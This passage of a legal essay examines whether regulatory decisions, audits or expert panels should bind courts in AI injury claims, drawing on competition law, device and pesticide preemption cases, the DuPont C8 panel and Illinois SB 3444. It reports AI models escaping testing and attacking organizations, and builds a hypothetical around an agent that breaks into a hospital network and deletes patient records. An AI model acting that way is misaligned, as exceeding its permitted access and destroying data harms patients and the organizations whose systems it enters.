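That approach suits a field in which an individual's complaint may be a low priority for a busy regulator. But it may also require a claimant with a favorable regulatory decision to prove the same violation again. The best argument for following competition law instead is that proving a violation twice would be expensive in AI cases, where the evidence is technical and the developer holds most of it.

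The question may soon matter in practice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but that the decision could slip to January. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic's had attacked three organizations. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers, which arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

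Neither company has been found in breach, and both can argue that the Act does not apply. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the Commission found that OpenAI had failed to assess the risk of an escape, Hugging Face could cite the decision in a damages claim. Hugging Face would still have to prove what the break-in cost and that a proper assessment would have prevented it.

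### Contested findings, settlements and delay

Binding decisions give developers more reason to contest regulatory cases. Suppose a developer faces a €20 million fine and damages claims worth €200 million. It expects to lose 40% of the claims by value (€80 million) without a binding decision and 70% (€140 million) with one. An adverse binding decision would therefore cost it €80 million in fines and extra damages, four times as much as the fine alone. A regulator with a small staff may respond by bringing fewer cases or settling them on weak terms.

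Enron's case is an example of such a settlement. EWS agreed to accept three findings of infringement in return for a much smaller fine. The rail regulator made no finding on whether EWS's board had planned to drive competitors out, or on how much damage Enron had suffered. The findings prevented EWS from denying the discrimination afterward, but they did not help Enron with the hardest part of its claim.

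The Commission can also close a competition case by making a company's promises legally binding. According to another briefing on Mondaq, such a decision does not establish whether the company's conduct was lawful. Meliá's settlement, by contrast, included a finding of infringement, so it bound the courts as fully as a contested decision would have.

US antitrust law is designed to reward early settlement. Under the Clayton Act, a judgment that the government wins against a company is prima facie evidence in private lawsuits, but a consent judgment entered before any testimony is not. The Act also denies issue preclusion to the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust findings. When companies settle early, injured customers therefore often have to prove the violation themselves.

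An AI regulator could publish agreed facts with every settlement, including the model version, the dates and the missing safeguards. Developers would settle less often on those terms. But a settlement without findings would be nearly useless to the patient, so fewer settlements may be acceptable, particularly if the regulator keeps the developer's confession confidential. EU competition law similarly protects the statements that companies make when they report a cartel or settle.

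Delay is harder to solve. Spain's competition authority decided in 2015 that Nissan and other carmakers had broken the rules. Nissan appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision only in 2021. A car buyer sued in March 2023, and Nissan argued that the claim was too late. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that the time limit could not start before the decision was final, because the decision did not bind the court hearing the claim until then. The ruling protects a claimant's right to sue but does not speed up compensation.

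Commission decisions help claimants earlier because they bind courts from the start unless an EU court annuls them. Heureka, a Czech price comparison service, sued Google in 2020 over conduct covered by a 2017 decision that Google was still challenging, and the Court of Justice confirmed that claimants may rely on such a decision. But the Commission had opened that investigation in 2010, and Google's last appeal failed only in 2024, by which time an AI model would be many generations out of date.

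The law should let a patient with kidney damage sue without waiting for a binding decision, prove breach in the ordinary way, and use such a decision if one is issued before trial. Courts should also be able to order the developer to hand over evidence in the meantime. The Court of Justice has allowed such orders even while a competition claim is on hold.

An unfavorable private audit is better treated as ordinary evidence than as a binding finding. The auditor has not held a hearing between opposing sides, taken sworn evidence or given the developer a right of appeal, so under *Utah Construction* it has not acted in a judicial capacity. A developer that chooses and pays an auditor does not thereby agree to be bound by the audit in court. In a voluntary scheme such as California's, making adverse audits binding would also discourage developers from hiring auditors.

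### The hospital case after a regulator's decision

Replace the auditor's March report with a decision by a state regulator. After a full hearing, it finds that the agent's permissions were far broader than its work required and that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent break-ins. The developer does not appeal. It updates the model in May without changing the permissions, and the break-in follows in June. In a state that lets outsiders use issue preclusion, the patient's claim would look like this:

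| Issue | Effect of the March decision | What the patient must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Were the permissions careless in March? | Conclusive | Nothing |
| Were they still careless in June? | Conclusive only if nothing important had changed | The May update left the permissions and the risk much the same |
| Did they cause the injury? | None | Narrower permissions would have stopped the break-in, and a doctor who saw the deleted note would have chosen another drug |
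| How much is the injury worth? | None | Medical costs, lost income and suffering |

The developer would contest the second row. Suppose the regulator had put the yearly risk of destroyed records at 2%, which made the $400,000 limit on permissions worth buying under the Hand formula. If the May update made the agent more cautious and halved the risk to 1%, the limit would have been worth only $200,000. The developer could therefore have been careless in March but reasonable in June, even though the permissions had not changed.

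The effect of a regulator's decision also depends on the legal standard it applied. If the statute required every feasible precaution, the decision would not establish that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The developer would still be bound by the facts essential to the decision, such as how broad the permissions were and whether it could have narrowed them. In many states the patient could also argue that breaking a safety rule is itself a breach of duty.

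A second patient injured that night could use the March decision in the same way, so two juries could no longer disagree about whether the permissions were careless in March, though they could still disagree about the May update. If the regulator had cleared the developer in March, its decision would not bind either patient, so both could still try to prove that the permissions were careless.

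## The view that experts should settle technical facts and courts the rest

In EU competition law, a regulator's finding binds only the company that lost. Under another approach, whether a finding is binding depends on the kind of question it answers, not on who won. Experts decide technical facts, such as how often an AI agent breaks into other people's networks, and their answers bind both sides. Judges decide what the law requires, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer met that requirement. American courts have long divided work with federal agencies in roughly this way. The arrangement is much rarer in injury cases, but DuPont and tens of thousands of its neighbors agreed to try it.

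### How courts review an agency's facts

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision in court, the judge does not normally decide the facts again. Many statutes make the agency's findings conclusive if "substantial evidence" supports them, which means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. A judge may therefore have to uphold a finding that he or she thinks is probably wrong.

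*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how little backing an expert's testimony may need. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits, and an expert testified about how many jobs he could still do. Biestek's lawyer asked for the surveys behind her numbers, but she declined to hand them over. The judge at the hearing relied on her testimony anyway and denied the claim. The Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically prevent the testimony from counting as substantial evidence.

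This test would work poorly in the hospital case. One regulator could put the yearly risk of destroyed records at 1% and another at 2%, each relying on a competent expert, and a court would have to uphold either figure. On the earlier numbers, that difference determines whether the developer was negligent. A statute that adopted the test should at least require the experts to share their data with both sides.

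In a 1936 case about stockyard prices, the Supreme Court said that Congress can make an agency's findings of fact conclusive, as long as the agency holds a fair hearing and acts on evidence. But the usual review statutes cover challenges to an agency's own decision, not a patient's lawsuit against a company. To make technical findings binding in such a lawsuit, a legislature would have to write a new rule, or the parties would have to agree to one.

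### Who decides what risk is acceptable

For 40 years, federal courts also deferred to agencies on some questions of law. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. An agency's view can still help persuade them, especially if the agency has explained it thoroughly and held it consistently.

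An AI regulator's power to set the standard would then depend largely on how Congress worded the statute. If an Act required only that developers keep the risk from their agents "acceptable", judges would decide what that meant, and the regulator's opinion that 1% a year was low enough would carry only persuasive weight. If Congress instead told the regulator to define acceptable risk by rule, the 1% figure would probably stand. The Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can delegate such choices, and that words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" can leave an agency some flexibility. Judges would still check that the regulator had stayed within its authority and given sensible reasons.

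Neither version would settle the patient's negligence claim, because state case law defines "reasonable care" and a federal regulator cannot define it unless Congress displaces the state rule.

*Loper Bright* was a suit against the government, whereas *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) was a private claim for damages, which makes it closer to the patient's situation. A chiropractic practice sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was under way, the Federal Communications Commission answered a question from an unrelated company and ruled that the fax statute did not cover online fax services. Nobody challenged the ruling within the 60 days the law allowed. The trial court considered itself bound by the ruling and stopped the people who had received the faxes online from suing as a class.

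The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Unless Congress has expressly ruled it out, a court hearing such a case must interpret the statute for itself, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". One of the Court's reasons was that some businesses affected by a ruling may not have existed during the 60 days allowed for challenging it. That reason applies at least as strongly to a patient injured in June, after the time to challenge an AI regulator's March ruling has run out.

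Dissenting in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.*, Justice Elena Kagan objected that a judge who rejects an agency's reading has in effect declared its order invalid, a power the statute reserves for appeal courts that receive a timely challenge. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case notes that an agency and a court can hold conflicting interpretations of the same provision, and both remain in effect. A developer could therefore satisfy its regulator and still lose a lawsuit over the same provision. Congress can prevent this with explicit statutory language, as it did in the Clean Air Act. Since *McLaughlin* concerned only the meaning of a statute, it does not stop Congress from giving a regulator's technical findings more weight than its legal interpretations.

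### The C8 Science Panel

From the 1950s, DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The plant released C8 into the air, landfills and the Ohio River, and the chemical reached the drinking water of six districts in West Virginia and Ohio. Residents sued in 2001.

The residents could not yet prove that C8 caused disease in people. But West Virginia courts can order a company to pay for medical exams for people who are not yet ill if it exposed them to a toxic chemical and raised their risk of disease. The Regulatory Review's *Can Personal Injury Plaintiffs Regulate Dangerous Chemicals?* (2021) explains that this made a trial riskier for DuPont, which settled in November 2004. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) puts the settlement at $107 million, including $70 million for the residents.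 DuPont also agreed to pay for water treatment and for research by three epidemiologists, scientists who study disease in populations. The two sides chose the epidemiologists together.

This C8 Science Panel had to decide, one disease at a time, whether a link with C8 among the residents was more likely than not. The Sixth Circuit's *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022), a later ruling by a federal appeals court, sets out the legal effect of each answer:

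- If the panel found a probable link, DuPont could not contest general causation, meaning that C8 is capable of causing the disease. It could still contest specific causation, meaning that C8 caused the disease in a particular person, and it kept most other defenses.
- If the panel found no probable link, residents could never sue DuPont over that disease, even if later research found a link.

Residents also agreed not to sue over their illnesses until the panel had finished.

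The settlement money helped produce the data the panel needed. The residents voted to make their payments depend on a medical examination. Each person received $150 for a health survey and $250 for a blood sample, and 69,030 took part in 13 months. A second laboratory checked some of the blood results and found the first laboratory's early measurements were about 30% too high, so the project retested roughly 25,000 samples. The panel then carried out 11 studies over five years, according to one of them, *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*.

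By late 2012 the panel's three scientists had found probable links between C8 and six diseases, and none for about 50 others. The six were kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy (including preeclampsia). The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) found a probable link to ulcerative colitis but not to Crohn's disease, lupus, multiple sclerosis, rheumatoid arthritis or type 1 diabetes. The first probable link triggered DuPont's promise to spend up to $235 million on monitoring residents' health, according to Holtcamp's *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination* (2012).

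About 3,500 residents with linked diseases then sued, and a federal judge in Ohio handled the cases together. Juries heard five of the claims.

| Claimant | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carla Bartlett (2015) | Kidney cancer | $1.6 million |
| David Freeman (2016) | Testicular cancer | $5.1 million, plus $500,000 in punitive damages |
| Kenneth Vigneron (2016–17) | Testicular cancer | $2 million, plus $10.5 million in punitive damages |
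| Travis Abbott (2020) | Testicular cancer, twice | $40 million, plus $10 million for his wife, which the judge cut to $250,000 |
| Mrs. Swartz (2020) | Kidney cancer | The jury could not agree |

After the first three verdicts, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,550 lawsuits for $670.7 million while denying wrongdoing (DuPont, 2017). The average was about $189,000 per lawsuit. In 2021 the companies settled about 95 more, along with claims not yet filed, for $83 million.

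The Abbott trial shows how a binding finding works. The judge told the jurors to "treat as proven" that C8 can cause testicular cancer. Abbott's medical expert started from that finding and ruled out other causes one by one. The judge did not let DuPont's expert testify about the cause of Abbott's own cancer because the expert had not accepted C8 as a possible cause. The jury still had to decide whether C8 had caused Abbott's cancer. The same jury heard the Swartz case, and the Sixth Circuit took the split between the two cases as a sign that jurors understood they had to decide this question themselves.

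That jury did not decide whether DuPont had been careless, because the judge held that the three earlier verdicts had already settled the question under the doctrine of issue preclusion. The panel played no part in that ruling. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas expressed "serious doubts" about this use of the doctrine, but the Supreme Court declined to hear DuPont's appeal.

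DuPont's main complaint about how the panel's findings were used was about dose. It wanted to argue that Abbott in particular had absorbed too little C8 to cause his cancer. The courts rejected this because the settlement covered anyone who had drunk water with at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8 for a year, and they read the panel's finding as applying to all of them. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that residents with the other 50 or so diseases could not avoid the panel's findings by proving an unusually high dose. After the Vigneron verdict, a DuPont spokesman said that the trial rulings had "misrepresented the findings" of the panel, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Jury Orders DuPont to Pay $10.5M over Leaked Chemical* (2017).

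The courts' reading was fair, given what both sides had signed. But DuPont's objection would be much stronger if a legislature had imposed the panel, because a link across a whole population does not show that the lowest dose in it is dangerous. An AI statute would raise the same difficulty if it made a finding about "the agent" binding without specifying which model versions, permissions and kinds of network the finding covered.

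### Consent, delay and later evidence

The panel's findings could bind people mainly because both sides accepted the terms before anyone knew the answers. DuPont paid for the research because a finding of no link would end its liability. The residents accepted that risk because they had little other hope of proving that C8 made people ill. Since the two sides had picked the scientists together, neither could easily call them biased afterward. A court also approved the deal on behalf of the residents who had not negotiated it.

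It also helped that the parties fixed the standard of proof in advance, that the scientists had money and access to the people they were studying, and that nobody asked the scientists whether DuPont had behaved reasonably.

The process was slow. Almost eight years passed between the settlement and the panel's last findings, and nearly 11 between the settlement and the first verdict. Seriously ill residents could not sue over their illnesses while the research continued. A panel investigating an AI incident could work much faster, because an evaluator can run the same agent through thousands of simulated networks in a day and does not have to wait for cancers to appear. But the panel would need the exact model version and the original logs, so the developer would have to preserve both as soon as it learned of the incident.

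Binding findings can also become outdated. A 2025 review, *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, argues that newer research casts doubt on the links to kidney cancer and thyroid disease. In 2023, however, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, although it called the evidence from human studies of kidney and testicular cancer limited. The Regulatory Review reports that later research has also found links the panel did not. Residents whose diseases the panel did not link to PFOA in 2012 cannot use any of this newer evidence.

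This problem would be smaller for a finding about one past event, such as what an agent did on a particular night in June. The event does not change, though better tests might change the estimate of how likely it was. A general finding that agents of a certain type are safe would become outdated much faster.

### Neutral experts whose findings do not bind

Courts can get some of the same benefits without making an expert's findings binding. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge may appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. Both sides can question the expert and call their own, and the jury can reject the expert's opinion. Judges rarely use the rule. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about one in five federal trial judges said they had ever appointed one.

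The best-known appointment came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases, appointed a panel of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers recorded the scientists' testimony on video so that courts across the country could use it.

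Juries did not have to believe the panel, but its report badly weakened the remaining claims. The report came too late to help Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. The women's lawyers tried to disqualify one panelist over his financial dealings with implant makers, but the judge refused. Such disputes are harder to avoid when a judge picks the experts, and it would be difficult to find AI experts who have never worked for or taken money from a major developer.

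In 1967, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious system, which became known as the science court. Advocates for each side would list their factual claims and challenge each other's. Scientists from neighboring fields, with no stake in the dispute, would then rule on the claims still contested and publish their conclusions, without commenting on policy. A presidential advisory group worked out a trial version in 1976, but no government made it permanent.

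In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor suggested a science court to settle a dispute over the health risks of a high-voltage power line. The attempt failed because the two sides never agreed on which questions the court would consider. Farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether the state needed it at all. The hospital patient might similarly object to a panel that measured the agent's failure rate but could not consider whether the developer should have released the agent.

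A court can also put a case on hold and send a question to a regulator under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction. In *United States v. Western Pacific Railroad* (1956), the army had shipped napalm bombs without fuses. The railroads wanted to charge their high rate for incendiary bombs, while the army thought it should pay the lower rate for gasoline in drums. The Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission should decide which rate applied, because the answer depended on why bombs cost more to carry.

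This method is weak because the regulator may not answer. In 2013 three federal judges asked the Food and Drug Administration whether companies could label food "natural" if it contained genetically modified ingredients, and the agency declined to answer. The method also requires a regulator with relevant expertise, but no federal agency yet has general responsibility for the safety of AI models.

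The law professor Catherine Sharkey wants courts to draw on regulators' work more routinely. Her "agency reference model" concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including injury claims. A court would check the record to see whether the regulator had studied the risk that led to the claimant's injury, rather than accept the regulator's bare assertion that its rules displace the claim. The court could also ask the regulator for its views.

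Sharkey's question would be useful even where preemption is not at issue. In the hospital case, a regulator's general approval would deserve little weight if the regulator had never tested the agent for unauthorized access. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she takes medical products as a model because regulators and courts both oversee them.

None of the American AI laws and bills described so far fully adopts this division, in which experts' technical findings are binding and legal questions stay open. California's agencies came closest in their November report, which proposed that the state set the safety standard and IVOs test whether developers meet it. But that is a plan for regulation and would not bind a jury. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, but gives those alerts no special weight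 in damages claims.

### The hospital case with a panel

Suppose the developer and the patient agree to a panel of three experts on the C8 model. They might divide the questions like this:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What permissions did the agent have in June, and which records did it delete? | Panel |
| Would narrower permissions have stopped the break-in? | Panel |
| How likely was such an incident, with and without the limit? | Panel |
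| What would the limit have cost, and which features would customers have lost? | Panel |
| Did the developer owe the patient a duty, and whose losses count? | Judge |
| Should a reasonable developer have limited the permissions? | Jury |
| Would the doctor have read the deleted note and chosen another drug? | Jury |
| How much is the injury worth? | Jury |

The doctor's choice is a question of fact, but the jury should decide it because the answer depends mostly on whether jurors believe the doctor. Experts on AI agents are no better than jurors at judging the doctor's credibility, though they are much better at reading the agent's logs.

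A panel would rarely be worth its cost for one patient with a modest injury. It makes more sense if the agent damaged records at many hospitals, because the claimants could then share the expense. Patients injured after the agreement would not have consented to it, so they could still dispute the findings.

### When a binding probability decides breach

The third row of the table is the problem, because under the Hand formula a single binding probability could decide breach, which is listed in the table as a question for the jury.

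Requiring the panel to report a range is a partial answer. If the panel reported the earlier range of 1% to 2%, the jury could still decide either way on breach, but the range would limit what the parties could argue. The patient's lawyer could not tell the jury that the risk was 10%, and the developer could not call the break-in a one-in-a-million accident.

The panel should also say which assumptions separate the top of the range from the bottom. It might find that the risk was 1% if hospital networks are about as well protected as the test networks, and 2% if many hospitals run old, unpatched software. The hospital's technical staff could then testify about what the hospital was running and what the developer knew about it. Jurors can judge that sort of evidence, and it would give them a reason to choose one figure over the other.

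Before the panel starts work, the judge should decide the legal questions its numbers depend on, including whose losses count and what a reasonable developer could have known in May.

A more cautious rule would make only the raw test results binding and treat any probability based on them as ordinary expert opinion. That would protect the jury's role, but it might settle little. Suppose the agent completed 30 million simulated tasks without a break-in. At a million tasks a year, that result is statistically consistent with any yearly risk from zero to about 10%, even if the simulations were perfectly realistic. The parties would still need rival experts to argue about the yearly risk, which is the number that matters most.

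Even a range that fully reflects the uncertainty in the evidence will sometimes decide the case. If the panel found a yearly risk of 0.6% to 0.9% without the limit and 0.5% with it, the limit would have been worth at most $160,000 a year, far less than the $400,000 it cost. A judge using the formula would have to rule for the developer. This is not necessarily a fault, since judges already take a case away from the jury when the evidence supports only one outcome. The danger is that the panel might give a narrower range than the evidence justifies, and the substantial-evidence test would do little to catch this. The patient's expert should be able to examine the panel's data and ask the judge to widen the range before it binds anyone.

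## The view that expert approval should end the claim

When the C8 panel found no link between the chemical and a disease, DuPont's neighbors permanently lost the right to sue over that disease, as they had agreed in advance. Under some statutes, official approval of a product also blocks claims by people who never agreed to such terms, however strong the evidence that the maker was careless. American courts already apply this rule to certain medical devices and, since June 2026, to health warnings on pesticide labels. An Illinois bill would have given frontier AI developers similar protection in the largest disasters without requiring anyone to approve their models.

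### The case for finality

Jurors see the person a product hurt but not the people it helped. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on this point in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst while doctors were opening a patient's blocked artery. He thought jurors were probably less able than agency experts to weigh a device's benefits against its dangers, according to Health Imaging's *Supreme Court protects FDA-approved medical devices from lawsuits*. In the hospital case, narrower permissions might have prevented the break-in, but they might also have slowed repairs during a network outage at another hospital, whose patients would not be in court.

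*Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report, lists uniform national standards among the main arguments for making expert approval final, along with the approving agency's expertise and the danger that lawsuits will delay useful products. Uniformity matters to a developer that sells the same AI agent in every state.

Vaccines provide the best evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

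The comparison between vaccines and AI agents is imperfect. Vaccinated people spread less disease, so a vaccine protects many people who never pay for it, and its maker cannot charge for that benefit. In contrast, most of the benefit of a network-maintenance agent goes to the company that rents it. The developer can therefore raise the price to cover expected claims, and if customers refuse to pay it, the agent may not be worth its risks.

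All these arguments also assume that a competent body has examined the risk and found it acceptable. The Illinois bill did not require that.

### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on February 4, 2026. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It protects their developers only against claims for "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model either helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

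A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would lead it to act, and how it reduces the risks. The transparency report summarizes the test results. Developers may redact both documents to protect trade secrets. Nobody outside the company has to check either document, let alone find the model safe. The protocol must describe "whether and how" the developer will use third parties to assess risk, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it will use none. Even the affirmative defense in California's original SB 813 required a certifier's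 approval.

The second condition covers only the period before release. On a literal reading, a developer could stop monitoring a model the day after releasing it and keep its protection, as long as stopping was not reckless.

The bill also offers two shortcuts. A developer that has written a similar protocol is "deemed to have complied" if it agrees to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. An agreement with a federal agency has the same effect if it gives the agency access to the developer's models, facilitates evaluations, and lets the government release information about models that are already public. Neither shortcut depends on what an evaluation finds. An agency could test a model, conclude it was dangerous and publish that conclusion, and the developer would still be deemed to have complied.

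The shortcuts may even weaken the exception for intentional and reckless conduct. That exception is in the same subsection as the publication requirements, and the bill deems a developer that uses a shortcut to have complied with the whole subsection. A court would probably refuse to excuse deliberate harm on that basis, but the drafters could have avoided the question.

OpenAI supported the bill in April. A spokesperson said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its policy officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's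 state of mind. The bill would have made victims of the worst disasters prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability for some AI harms, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

By mid-May OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's central provision, the liability safe harbor, and had merely been silent about it. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the written testimony. This position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier testimony for the bill, which the sponsor had described as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI and Anthropic both later backed SB 315, the audit requirement that Illinois enacted in July.

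During the debate over SB 315, the technology industry group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. If TechNet is right, a favorable audit should not end an injured person's claim.

SB 3444 has not reached a vote in the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate repeatedly extended the bill's committee deadline. In the last recorded action, on May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

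### Device approvals of different depth

Two cases against the same manufacturer show that federal approval of a medical device can preempt, or displace, a state injury claim, depending on what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990. The FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the faulty component because it was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Reviews of this type took about 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue because the FDA had compared the component with an older one but had not decided that either was safe.

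The catheter in *Riegel* had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA must find reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The Justice Department told the Court that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and had to weigh the device's probable benefits against its risks. The Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic, under the same preemption clause that had not barred Lohr's claims.

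Even after premarket approval, a patient can still sue a manufacturer for violating the FDA's requirements, because such a claim adds no requirements to federal law. The Congressional Research Service notes that most new high-risk devices reached the market through the shorter review, so their makers did not get the protection that Medtronic won in *Riegel*.

An audit of whether a developer followed its own framework resembles the review in *Lohr*. However long the audit takes, it still compares the developer's conduct with a document that may itself permit a dangerous agent.

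### Drugs and the maker's power to add a warning

The FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as it reviews high-risk devices, yet patients can usually still sue over an approved brand-name drug's warnings. Congress wrote no general preemption clause for prescription drugs. Brand-name manufacturers can also strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a jury found the warning inadequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Trial News, a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, explains that the FDA's power to approve or reject a label change does not automatically displace state claims. To block Levine's claim, Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the agency would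 have rejected a stronger warning.

*Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019) clarified what counts as clear evidence. Hundreds of patients said that Merck's bone drug Fosamax had caused their thigh bones to break. Merck had proposed a warning about stress fractures, but the FDA rejected it. The Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides whether the FDA's response bars the claim. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the claim is barred only if the manufacturer fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required and the FDA told the manufacturer that it would not approve that warning. SCOTUSblog reports that "clear evidence" means an irreconcilable conflict between federal and state law, not an unusually high standard of proof.

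An agency's decision therefore ends a claim against a drug maker only if the agency considered and refused the warning at issue. To use the same defense in the hospital case, an AI developer would have to show that it told a regulator why the agent might need narrower permissions and that the regulator forbade them. This is unlikely, because developers can usually restrict their own products without asking anyone.

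### The 2026 ruling on pesticide labels

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) extended *Riegel* to pesticides. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. The federal pesticide statute prohibits states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. On June 25, the Court held 7–2 that this clause barred Durnell's claim.

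Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated *Riegel* as settling the question. He distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which the Court had let farmers pursue claims that a pesticide had damaged their crops. He said the EPA had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked, but it does review health warnings. He also stressed that Monsanto had to use the approved label or risk federal penalties, and that the law does not ordinarily punish people for doing what the government required.

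Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. Under the statute, a pesticide's registration is "prima facie evidence" of compliance but is not a defense to violations of the statute, including its labeling rules. Jackson argued that the majority had treated this evidence as conclusive proof. Kavanaugh replied that the provision concerns only enforcement by the EPA, and that Monsanto was relying on a specific decision about cancer warnings, not on registration alone.

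Jackson gave an example of an approval that proved wrong. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn of leaks. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it penalized Monsanto for selling a mislabeled pesticide.

The majority answers that the EPA can correct such mistakes. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, anyone can petition for a change, and the EPA must review each registration every 15 years. But this process did not work smoothly for glyphosate. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the health findings in the EPA's 2020 decision because the evidence did not adequately support the agency's conclusion about cancer. The majority mentions that ruling only in a citation. A similar process for AI models would have to be far faster, because developers replace them within months.

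*Durnell* also matters for drafting a federal AI statute. The pesticide and medical device clauses bar certain state "requirements" without mentioning lawsuits, but the Court counts the duties enforced in injury suits as requirements. Congress could therefore end many AI injury claims by making federal approval compulsory and forbidding states to impose different requirements, perhaps without most legislators noticing. Drafters who want to keep those claims should say so in the statute. A voluntary certificate is less likely to end those claims, because it does not oblige the developer to do anything.

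Kavanaugh's point about fairness has little force in the hospital case. As the majority read the rules, Monsanto could not add a cancer warning on its own, but nobody had ordered the developer to leave the agent's permissions broad.

### Michigan's experiment with drug immunity

States can also make approval final under their own law. In 1995 Michigan passed a statute that protected a drug maker from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. No other state gave drug makers such broad protection. The statute would have barred the claim that Levine won in Vermont.

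The Michigan law made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or deliberately withheld information that would have led the FDA to refuse approval. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), a federal appeals court narrowed the second exception, holding that patients could use it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed two years later. Any AI statute with a similar exception should specify that a court can decide whether the developer deceived the expert body.

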